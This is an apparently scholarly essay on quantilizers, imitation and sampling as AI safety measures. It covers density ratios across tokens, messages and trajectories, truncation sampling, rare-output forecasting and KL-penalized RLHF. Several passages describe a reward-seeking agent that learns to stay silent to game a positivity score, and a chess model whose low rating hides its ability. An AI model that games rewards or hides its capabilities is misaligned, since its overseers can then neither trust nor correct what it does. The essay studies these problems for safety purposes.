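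A low rating can hide a model's ability. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions where Maia-2 blunders when given the lowest rating but finds the best move when given a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating. For ratings below 1200, retraining only the network's final layer raised how often it found the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%. The low rating had changed how Maia-2 used its knowledge but hadn't removed it. But the researchers trained the new layer on moves that Maia-2 already found at its highest rating, so the result doesn't show hidden ability beyond that level.

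Imitators can also infer a skill level from the moves themselves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), by Adam Karvonen, finds a direction in a chess model's internal activity that tracks player skill. Adding this "skill vector" raised the larger model's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish by up to 2.6 times in games from random boards, but only slightly in games from the normal starting position. This is possibly because random positions resemble those reached by weak players, so the model plays weakly unless the vector overrides its estimate of their skill.

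A prompt can contain conflicting evidence about skill. Nicholas Carlini, writing in 2023 about chess with a general language model, describes a game record that names Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, but opens with both sides moving their kings out on the second move, a well-known joke. Carlini explains that the model continues the record in whatever way is most likely and isn't trying to win. A high rating in the heading therefore doesn't guarantee good play, because the moves suggest that the players are fooling around. By the same reasoning, a program full of bugs is evidence of a careless programmer, and a faithful imitator should continue it with more bugs.

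### Asking for more than anyone has done

In the example of skill and luck, a request for a performance of x selects people whose average skill is x/2. If human skill has a ceiling, this average can't keep rising with x forever. Suppose nobody has a skill above 4, a level that about one person in 30,000 would otherwise exceed. The table shows the average skill behind each requested performance, which is also the average performance expected from a fresh attempt.

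| Requested performance | Average skill selected |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 3.9 |

Beyond a certain point, asking for higher quality only implies a luckier author, and the imitator's results level off just below the best that humans can do. This assumes that the prompt still suggests a skilled author. If a prompt presents the text as the work of a superhuman intelligence, the most likely authors are novelists, advertisers and jokers, so a faithful imitator should write like them.

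The likely author changes again once capable AI systems have written part of the training data. Suppose they wrote one text in a thousand, and that one in a thousand AI texts, but only one in a hundred million human texts, is better than nearly anything a person could write. AI systems then wrote about 99% of the texts at that level. A prompt that successfully asks for such quality mostly selects AI authors, and it doesn't select for trustworthy ones. Hubinger and colleagues focus on avoiding this problem, which generalizes Jermyn's worry about imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a biologist.

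They suggest asking for more work from a human author instead of asking for a better author. A user could condition the model on a researcher starting a project and then ask for the results a year later. The imagined author is still human, though the result may be better than anything a person could write in one sitting. But the model has to predict a year of research, and Allie's shortfall at 2500 suggests that an imitator may fail when the author's answer depends on long calculation.

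Chess models could test what happens beyond the human range, because their ratings are numbers that a user can set freely. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, describes how Maia-3 represents a rating k as a blend of two learned vectors:

e(k) = (1 − k/5000) × weak + (k/5000) × strong.

The formula accepts ratings up to 5000, far above any human player's. Litman varied the rating from 700 to 2500 and found that the computation behind each move shifted steadily toward later layers of the network. For the tactics he tested most closely, it shifted by about half a layer to nearly a full layer out of eight, and for at least some of them it shifted fastest at low ratings. He didn't test ratings above 2500, so his results don't show whether play would keep improving, level off or break down.

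If a prompt asks for a better-than-human answer and the model produces one, the quantilizer guarantee means almost nothing, as with the Sudoku puzzles, because people would hardly ever produce that answer themselves. The guarantee can be much stronger if the model only matches a highly skilled person, but then the user doesn't get the better answer they asked for.

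## Tokens, messages or whole trajectories: the unit of selection

A quantilizer selects among actions, but its definition doesn't specify what counts as one action. For a language model working through a long task, an action could be a token, a message or the whole trajectory, meaning everything the model does from start to finish. The choice makes no difference to plain sampling, but it can enormously change the quantilizer's guarantee if there is any selection.

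### How the density ratio compounds

Suppose an agent negotiates a price over 20 messages. People send a firm reply half the time and a friendly one half the time, whatever came before, and utility rises with the number of firm replies. A 0.5-quantilizer that treats each message as an action sends a firm reply every time. Only one human negotiator in 1,048,576 would do that, so the trajectory's density ratio is about a million. A 0.5-quantilizer that treats the whole negotiation as one action draws from the firmer half of human negotiations and sends about 11.8 firm replies on average. No negotiation becomes more than twice as likely as it is among people.

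The ratios multiply because the probability of a trajectory is a product:

S(x₁, …, xₙ)/P(x₁, …, xₙ) = [S(x₁)/P(x₁)] × … × [S(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)/P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

If no factor exceeds 1/q, the product can't exceed (1/q)ⁿ. The table assumes that each message has 100 tokens.

| Unit of selection | Number of choices | Largest density ratio of the trajectory at q = 0.5 | q per choice that keeps it to 2 |
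|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2,000 | About 10⁶⁰² | 0.99965 |
| Message | 20 | About 1 million | 0.966 |
| Whole trajectory | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

How much these huge factors matter depends on whether the harm comes from individual messages or from a whole sequence of them. If each firm reply annoys the seller a little, the annoyance adds up, and the agent that selects each message causes only twice as much as people do. If the seller walks out only after 20 firm replies in a row, people cause this once in a million negotiations and the agent causes it every time.

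Taylor warns against simply assuming that the cost of a series of actions is the sum of their individual costs. She imagines a program that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each trade as a zero or a one and runs the record as software after a million trades. Under the base distribution, each trade is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. Some sequence of trades would encode a dangerous AI, and an agent that followed it would have a density ratio of 2 on each trade and 2 to the power of a million overall. Taylor doesn't expect this from an agent that quantilizes each trade independently, but she points out that the additive assumption can't rule it out. She leaves open whether a better assumption could permit independent choices and still exclude this case.

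Selecting whole trajectories avoids the problem but gains much less. According to Taylor's MIRI paper, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that good and bad luck average out over many choices, so few trajectories stand out. If message values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, picking each message from the top half gains 0.80 per message. Picking a whole trajectory of n messages from the top half gains 0.80/√n per message, which is 0.18 over 20 messages and 0.08 over 100.

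Still, selecting whole trajectories yields a higher return for the same risk. In another of Taylor's examples, an agent names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. With q = 1/8 in each game separately, it earns 1.875 on average with a density ratio of 64. With q = 1/8 applied to the pair, it earns 1.67 on average with a ratio of 8. If it selected pairs with a ratio of 64, it would earn 1.88, slightly more than by selecting in each game separately.

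### Quantilizing a policy

Unlike a trajectory chosen in advance, a policy can respond to what the other party says, because it specifies what to do in every situation that might arise. Vanessa Kosoy worked out how to quantilize policies for Markov decision processes, which are standard models where the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state.

Kosoy attaches the hidden cost to states instead of complete histories. Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting less if the agent discounts the future. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

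average reward − η × the largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where σ is the human policy and η sets how heavily hidden costs count. The second term is a density ratio for time spent in states, so it doesn't multiply with each step. If human drivers spend 1% of their time too close to the car in front, a policy with a ratio of 2 spends at most 2% of its time there, however long the trip.

The result, which Kosoy calls a quantilal policy, is no longer a simple draw from the top fraction, because the agent has to travel from one state to another and so can't choose any mix of states it likes. But with the usual form of discounting, the policy depends only on the current state. Kosoy (2018) shows in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the number of states grows.

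This solution works poorly for language. A model's next token can depend on everything written so far, so the state is the entire text, and ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 already allow about 10⁴⁷ states. Every complete text is also its own state, so the density ratio is again that of the whole trajectory. A designer could describe the state more briefly, for example by the current offer and the seller's mood, but the guarantee would then cover only harms that depend on that description. In Taylor's trading example, the guarantee would not cover the danger if the description left out the recorded file.

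### Why token temperature doesn't sharpen whole texts

The choice of unit also matters when the program selects by likelihood. Karan and Du call it a common misconception that lowering the temperature at every token gives the same result as raising the probability of each whole text to a power. To see why it doesn't, compare the weights that the two methods give to a first token x. Sharpening whole texts adds up the sharpened probabilities of all texts that start with x:

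Σ p(x, f)^α = p(x)^α × Σ p(f | x)^α,

where f runs over the possible continuations. Token temperature gives x a weight of only p(x)^α. The two methods agree on the first token only if the second sum is the same for every x, and it usually isn't. The sum is 1 when a token has a single certain continuation and gets smaller as the continuations become more varied.

A two-token example shows the difference. Suppose a model writes "ab" with probability 0.44 and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.28 each. Setting α = 2 (a temperature of 0.5) gives the following results.

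| Text | Plain sampling | Token temperature 0.5 | Whole-text sharpening, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 38% | 55% |
| ba | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| bb | 28% | 31% | 22% |

Lowering the token temperature makes the most probable text, "ab", rarer than it is under plain sampling, where the first token is b 56% of the time. The lower temperature favors b as the first token, even though each text that starts with b is less likely than "ab".

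Karan and Du consider this an advantage of whole-text sharpening for reasoning. A likely next step can lead to many continuations that are each unlikely, and whole-text sharpening steers away from such steps, which is partly why they expected it to improve answers. The same preference can produce unrepresentative behavior in other tasks. If 1% of people answer a complaint with a standard form letter, and everyone else writes one of a million equally likely personal replies, whole-text sharpening at α = 2 sends the form letter 99% of the time. Token temperature sends it about 0.01% of the time, if the first token settles which kind of reply it will be. An operator who wants an agent to behave like most people would therefore get very different results from the two methods, even with the same model and α.

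This is an extreme case, but Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens.

### Decisions and answers as units

Most tokens in a long solution only carry out a decision made earlier. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where the model chooses a strategy near the start and then works through it. Karan and Du's sampler starts its rewrites at random points, so if the model chooses a strategy at token 20 of 1,000, only about 2% of rewrites start early enough to change it.

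Zhou and colleagues therefore start more of the rewrites where the model's uncertainty suddenly rises. They measure the entropy hₜ of the next-token distribution at every position and make the chance of starting there depend on the increase,

max(0, hₜ − hₜ₋₁).

They use the increase in entropy because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, while the model works out the consequences. To test whether these jumps mark decisions, they took one solution to each MATH500 problem, picked five positions with large jumps and five with very small ones, and rewrote the rest of the solution 16 times from each position. They report that jumps are a useful guide to decision points. Their sampler also did better than choosing starting points at random across several small models and four tests, and it beat best-of-n in most settings when both generated about the same number of tokens.

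In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the number of rewrites their method needs depends on the number of decisions, while with random starting points it can depend on the number of tokens. This suggests that a quantilizer should select among units larger than a token and smaller than a trajectory. If a solution of 1,000 tokens contains five decisions, selecting at q = 0.5 for each decision and sampling the rest without selection gives a density ratio of at most 2^5 = 32.

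Entropy is an imperfect guide to importance, though, because it may be high when a model chooses between two synonyms and low when the model deletes a file.

Final answers are another possible unit. In the voting example with three derivations of the correct answer, 12, sharpening whole solutions with α = 4 cut that answer's probability from 45% to 16%. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the probabilities of the solutions that reach each answer before sharpening the answers. If the reasoning stays unsharpened, this raises the probability of 12 to about 84%.

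Their method uses one exponent for the reasoning and another for the answer, so an operator can sharpen the reasoning only slightly and the answer strongly. In all twelve combinations of model and test, it had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared. That supports treating different routes to the same result as one action, at least when only the result matters. Grouping routes this way would be the wrong choice if some of them were harmful.

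### Ordinary steps, unusual courses

When the negotiating agent is firm 20 times in a row, no single message would seem strange to a person, but the whole sequence is rare. Someone who checked the messages one at a time would therefore find nothing wrong. Similarly, a sharpened chess model can choose a popular move every turn and still play a game that almost no human plays.

An imitator can also drift onto an unusual course without any selection. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classic analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step while in situations its demonstrator would encounter. A mistake may put it in a situation the demonstrator never faced, where its training offers no guidance, and it may then err at every remaining step. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T²ε,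 compared with Tε if it recovers at once.

The table shows the case where the imitator never recovers and ε is 0.001.

| Steps | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected bad steps if it recovers at once | Expected bad steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 |

Foster, Block and Misra reconsidered this result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied imitators trained by maximum likelihood on complete demonstrations, which is also how developers train base models on text. If a deterministic expert's policy is one of N candidates, and the imitator learns from n demonstrations, its expected loss is at most about

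R × ln(N)/n,

up to a constant factor, where R is the range of possible total rewards. The length of the task doesn't appear. It can return through R, if a longer task has more to lose, or through N, if the imitator has to learn a separate rule for every step.

The two results are compatible. Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed, so longer trajectories go wrong more often. Foster and colleagues limit the rate at which whole trajectories go wrong, and training on complete demonstrations directly reduces that rate. Similarly, the KL divergence between human texts and a model's texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over human texts. Maximum likelihood training therefore fits the model to whole texts, although it processes them one token at a time.

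This makes plain imitation look safer over long tasks than the older result suggests, but only if the training data contains enough complete demonstrations. People presumably leave few step-by-step records of jobs that take them weeks. A low average divergence also doesn't limit the density ratio of any particular trajectory.

Errors compound in experiments with language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many steps, a task that required no planning. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and the models made more mistakes when the record already contained mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. A faithful imitator of human text should also make more mistakes after earlier ones, just as it should write more bugs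 when continuing a buggy program.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine business over very long periods. Every model had some runs that went badly off course, for example after it misread a delivery schedule, and the agents rarely recovered. The failures weren't clearly connected to when the model's context window filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them. The models in both studies were more than plain imitators, and newer ones may recover better, but the pattern still resembles the one Ross and Bagnell described.

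### Choosing a unit

Selecting whole trajectories gives the clearest guarantee, and a utility function can judge them by their final result. But an operator needs about 1/q complete runs to select one. An agent can't try 20 emails on a real customer and then unsend them, so it would have to simulate the customer's replies. Picking the best simulated run would partly select for a customer who happened to be agreeable. Requests for a high score confuse skill with luck in the same way.

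Selecting among tokens takes little computation and lets the agent respond to everything that has happened so far, but a single token has no usefulness of its own. A program could score each token by the expected value of the finished text, though estimating that value requires generating many continuations or training another model to predict it. Lowering the temperature avoids this extra computation only because it selects for likelihood instead of usefulness.

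Messages seem the most practical unit for agents, provided that the operator limits selection over the whole run. For example, the agent could draw two candidates and send the better one for at most three messages, and sample the rest without selection. Each such choice at most doubles a message's probability, so the density ratio of the trajectory is at most 8. The agent can decide during the run which three messages are important enough, because the limit holds along every possible path. This requires generating at most three extra messages. However, the factor of 8 is relative to the imitator, so it doesn't include any drift away from human behavior during a long run.

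## Improbable actions: what the imitator's tail contains and what truncation removes

Taylor's guarantee extends to people only as far as the imitator matches them, and the match can fail completely for actions people avoid. Suppose people never take some action, but an imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence from people to the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so training hardly penalizes the error. But the density ratio of the imitator to people is infinite for that action, even with plain sampling.

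The view that plain sampling is moderate therefore depends on the imitator's tail, the huge number of outputs it gives very little probability. The tail includes both people's rare choices and things nobody would do.

### Why training leaves probability on things nobody writes

When people write a token that the model gave a probability of 0.001, the training loss of −ln p is 6.9 nats. At one in a million it is 13.8 nats, and at zero it is infinite. The opposite error, giving probability to tokens nobody would write, adds little loss. If a model moves 0.1% of its probability to such tokens, its other probabilities fall by 0.1%, which adds 0.001 nats per token.

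A model that can't rule tokens out should therefore give all of them some probability. Suppose that at one position in a thousand, people use a word the model can't predict. The loss is lowest if the model assigns exactly 0.1% to such words in total, but because it can't predict which word will appear, it has to spread that 0.1% over perhaps 50,000 tokens. The tail then has the right total probability, but almost none of its words fit the sentence, whereas a person's unexpected word does.

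Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, turn this into a simple picture of a language model:

P(x) = λ·P_human(x) + (1 − λ)·U(x),

where U is close to uniform over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1. They present this as an idealization. They also suggest a reason for the hedging, which is that developers often train on each text only once, so every update comes from text that is new to the model.

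The network's design adds to the problem. Even absurd continuations get some probability, because the softmax function can't output exactly zero (*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, 2022). *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) examines another source of error, the softmax bottleneck. A model computes the scores for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so there are many next-token distributions it can only approximate.

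### How one bad token derails a text

If 1 − λ is 0.1%, about 18% of 200-token texts contain at least one token drawn from U. One such token can make the rest of the text incoherent. Hewitt and colleagues show this by mixing a uniform distribution with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting which words followed the previous four in its training text. In one sample, a medical passage makes sense up to "a significant reduction in" and then turns into unrelated words, including "Hawking", "uncle" and "Volvo". The first bad word creates a phrase that never occurred in the training text, so the model has no counts for what comes next. The next word therefore also comes from the uniform distribution, and the text doesn't recover.

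Neural models generalize across similar phrases, so they don't fail this completely. But in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found a milder failure in GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average −ln p per token. Samples from a perfect imitator would have the same perplexity as human text.

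| Text | Perplexity | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |

Plain sampling produced text that was much less predictable, by the model's own probabilities, than human writing. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales included a made-up animal called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together have too much probability. They think that sampling draws these tokens too often, and that the resulting contexts make it hard for the model to return to normal text.

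More recent measurements suggest that the total probability models give to unlikely tokens may be about right. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran five open models, the oldest being GPT2-XL, over human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. On average, the models gave about 8% of their probability to tokens outside the 50 most likely, and the human writers chose such tokens 8.1% of the time. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that this aggregate match doesn't show that the models are calibrated. Hedging would produce the same match, with the right total spread over the wrong words.

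Their test also used human text as the context for every prediction, whereas a model generating text on its own continues from whatever bad tokens it has already sampled. This could explain why GPT-2's samples went wrong even if its tail was no heavier than it should have been. Larger models presumably need to hedge less, but some hedging lowers the loss of any model that is still uncertain.

### Truncation rules and their density ratios

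Truncation sampling removes the tail before each draw. If the kept tokens hold a share K of the probability, then

S(x) = P(x)/K for a kept token, and S(x) = 0 for any other.

Each kept token becomes 1/K times as likely, so the density ratio for one token is 1/K. The table compares what each rule keeps in two situations, with the density ratio in brackets. In the first, one word has a probability of 96%, as GPT-2 gives "Trump" when a document starts with "Donald". In the second, 10,000 words are equally likely.

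| Rule | What it keeps | One word at 96% | 10,000 equal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | The 50 most likely tokens | 50 words (at most 1.04) | 50 words (200) |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | The most likely tokens, until they reach 90% | 1 word (1.04) | 9,000 words (1.11) |
| Epsilon, 0.0009 | Tokens above 0.09% | Every word above 0.09% (at most 1.04) | No word passes |
| Eta, 0.0009 | Tokens above 0.09% or above 0.03·e^(−H), whichever is lower | Every word above 0.09% (at most 1.04) | All (1) |
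| Min-p, 0.1 | Tokens at least a tenth as likely as the top one | 1 word (1.04) | All (1) |

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because a fixed k keeps too many words when the model is confident and too few when many words would do. Hewitt and colleagues object that top-p can discard a word with a probability of 4% just because another word has 96%. Min-p has the same fault in this example. Hewitt and colleagues' own rule, eta-sampling, lowers its threshold when the entropy is high, and human judges found the long documents it produced more plausible.

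Top-p is the only one of these rules with a fixed ceiling on its density ratio. Since K is at least p, the ratio is at most 1/p, so at p = 0.9 no token becomes more than about 1.11 times as likely. Min-p usually has a low ratio but can have a high one. If one token has a probability of 1% and a thousand others have 0.099% each, min-p at 0.1 keeps only the first token and makes it a hundred times as likely.

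Even top-p's small factor compounds over a text. Over 200 tokens, the worst case at p = 0.9 is

(1/0.9)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4 billion.

At p = 0.95 it is about 29,000, and at p = 0.99 about 7.5. In the worst case, every step keeps exactly 90% of the probability. Only one plainly sampled text in 1.4 billion would then contain no excluded tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from those texts. Top-p sampling then has the same guarantee as a quantilizer of whole texts with a q of one in 1.4 billion. A harmful text with a base probability of one in a trillion could come up once in 700 draws.

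This extreme figure has the same weakness as Carey's q for prompts, because it matters only if harm is concentrated in the texts that survive. Truncation mostly removes nonsense, which is a good reason to expect less harm. But it filters individual words, and an extraordinary plan may consist entirely of ordinary words, as in the negotiation with 20 firm replies in a row. If such a plan takes 20 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, top-p at 0.9 keeps them all and can make the plan up to eight times as likely.

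### What a threshold can guarantee

Finlayson and colleagues prove that a high enough threshold removes every token that people would never use. Suppose the model never underestimates the log-probability of any token by more than δ. Each token other than i then has at least e^(−δ) times its human probability. Adding these up gives

1 − P(i) ≥ e^(−δ)·(1 − P_human(i)).

If people never use token i, this reduces to P(i) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ). A rule that discards every token with probability at or below 1 − e^(−δ) therefore keeps only tokens that people sometimes use.

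The theorem justifies the thresholds in common use only if the model is extremely accurate. For a threshold of 0.0009, δ can't exceed 0.0009, so the model may not underestimate any token's probability by more than about 0.09%. If it gives some token half its true probability, the guaranteed threshold rises to 0.5. The requirement is this strict because the proof allows for the worst case, where all the misplaced probability falls on one token. If the misplaced probability is spread evenly, as Hewitt and colleagues assume, much lower thresholds are enough. Even if the uniform part had a weight of 20%, it would give each of 50,000 tokens a probability of only four in a million. So the support for small thresholds comes more from this assumption, and from the better text that such thresholds produce, than from the theorem.

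Neither account restores Taylor's bound relative to people, because a guarantee that people sometimes use a token doesn't limit how much more often the model uses it. A token that people use with a probability of one in a million could have a probability of 1% under the model and still pass every rule in the table.

### Good choices that truncation removes

Garcés Arias and colleagues also counted how often people's own words fell outside each rule's limits.

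| Rule | Average number of tokens kept | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 86 | 8.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 211 | 4.7% |
| Epsilon, 0.0003 | 91 | 4.2% |
| Eta, 0.0009 | 89 | 5.3% |

Rules with a probability threshold excluded fewer of the tokens people chose than top-p at 0.9 did, while keeping about as many tokens overall, but they all excluded some. At an exclusion rate of 8%, a 200-token passage by a person contains on average 16 tokens that the program could never have produced. Truncation mostly removes the words that carry a text's meaning. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, top-k at 50 excluded 24.4% of the tokens in content words but only 2.7% of those in function words such as "the" and "of".

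Truncation produces text that looks normal word by word but is unusual as a whole. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize machine text from only two features, its average log-probability and the variety of its phrases. With top-p at 0.95, the classifier rated a machine text as more machine-like than a human one about 93% of the time, though the software's default settings may have truncated more than the stated p. Less truncation didn't consistently make GPT2-XL's text harder to detect, and text that is hard to detect isn't necessarily good.

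Losing rare actions that work matters more for the comparison with quantilizers. Suppose one negotiator in 50 opens with an unusual offer that gets the best price, and nobody else's offer starts with the same word. If more common first words account for at least 90% of the probability, top-p at 0.9 removes this offer at its first word. Best-of-n can't recover it, however large n is, because it never appears among the samples. A 0.02-quantilizer that ranks offers by price would make the unusual offer every time.

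### When a reward-seeking agent searches the tail

An agent that pursues a reward may find useful actions in the tail, which truncation treats as noise. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell) analyzes this danger for an agent that maximizes reward subject to a limit on its KL divergence from an imitator. The imitator is an ideal Bayesian. It gives every n-bit computer program that might describe its demonstrators an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, then updates the weights on what the demonstrators do.

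They prove in Theorem 1 that when something happens for the first time, then for any target expected reward below the maximum, some policy exceeds the target from then on and stays within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. The bound on the divergence depends on the lengths of the shortest programs that describe the reward, the new event, and a number that combines the target with the probability of the history up to then. It doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved or how long the agent keeps running.

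For every program in the mixture, the proof constructs a variant that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs and then predicts reward-seeking actions. If the switch takes 1,000 extra bits of code, the variant starts with at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the original's weight. The demonstrations can't change that ratio, because the event has never happened and both programs have made identical predictions. When it does happen, the imitator must assign some probability to its demonstrators now pursuing the reward whatever the consequences, even if they never would. An agent that adopts that behavior adds about 693 nats (1,000 × ln 2) to its KL divergence from the imitator, and does so only once.

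That is a large divergence for one decision but a small one for a long run. An agent allowed 0.04 nats per token could accumulate it in about 17,000 tokens. But a quantilizer of whole runs with q = 0.001 can make the behavior at most a thousand times as likely, and a thousand times 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is still practically zero. So the theorem is a strong objection to limits on average divergence, but hardly an objection to a firm limit on the density ratio.

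More demonstrations help very little. They make simple new events scarcer, but Cohen and his coauthors prove that the complexity of the simplest new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The agent's reward was another program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies were. The agent could diverge from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode.

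The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing, because the student tends to answer silence with silence and each empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the agents' allowed divergence from the base model, but after those the base model itself gave further silence a high probability. With a limit of 20 nats, the agents also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more empty replies. With a limit of 10 nats, they stayed silent only part of the time.

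An allowance of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the base model shows it once in about 22,000 episodes. The paper argues that a teacher who keeps ignoring a student's remarks is not behaving as people do, and probably appears in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, picked the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. In longer episodes with the same total allowance, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20.

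The authors acknowledge that the theory describes an unrealistic learning algorithm and that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Silence was a simple behavior, but not for the reason the theory gives, which is that it maximized the reward. The experiment still shows that a small allowance can let an agent behave very differently from its demonstrators when the imitator assigns some probability to a simple pattern.

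Their proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every explanation of the demonstrators that is still credible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action 20%, 10% and 0%, the action gets zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If it keeps the true explanation, it never gives an action a higher probability than people do. A density ratio of t relative to this imitator is then at most t relative to people, so Taylor's bound would apply to people after all. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and it might often ask for help.

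Plain sampling doesn't have the problem in the theorem, because it doesn't search for anything. According to the paper, such simple behaviors are fairly unlikely when someone samples directly from the imitator. If Mixtral's teacher falls silent once in 22,000 episodes, plain sampling produces the silence only at that rate. The original error remains, because the imitator still does some things more often than people do.

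### Rare outputs at scale

A low probability isn't reassuring if the number of queries is large enough. If the imitator produces an output with a probability of one in a million, the output should appear about a thousand times in a billion queries, whereas people who produce it with a probability of one in a billion would give it about once in as many answers. Tests before release would probably miss the difference, because a thousand queries have only a 0.1% chance of producing the output even once. A 95% chance would require about three million queries.

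*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict such outputs without seeing one. The method estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. The few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The paper found that −ln Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so a developer can fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to larger n.

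Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have an elicitation probability Q of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further factor of ten, the riskiest query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of a thousand queries, with one response to each, would most likely have found nothing.

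Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

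These forecasts assume that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers, and they depend heavily on which ten queries happen to rank highest. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, as an easier substitute for judging whether a response was useful. The method can estimate how often a rare output will occur, but we would need a comparable estimate for people to tell whether the model produces it more often than they do.

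## How preference tuning narrows the human distribution

Most people use assistants rather than base models. To make an assistant, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a base model on example answers. They then tune the model on preferences, and many finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Each stage changes the model's output probabilities, so an assistant at temperature 1 no longer samples from the distribution that the base model learned from human text.

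### The tuned model as a Bayesian update

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to score highly on a reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy that maximizes reward alone would lose all variety and put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore usually subtract from the reward a penalty, with weight β, for KL divergence from the original model. The best policy is then the exponential rule, which multiplies each text's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the text's reward, and then rescales.

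Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule. The original model P is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and the tuned model P\* is the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight relative to the prior.

Suppose people give answers A and B to a question equally often, and raters prefer A in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the standard assumption in RLHF, the difference in reward is the log of the odds that raters prefer A, which is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. After tuning, the odds of A are e^(0.20/β).

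| β | Probability of A | Entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 99.996% | 0.0005 |

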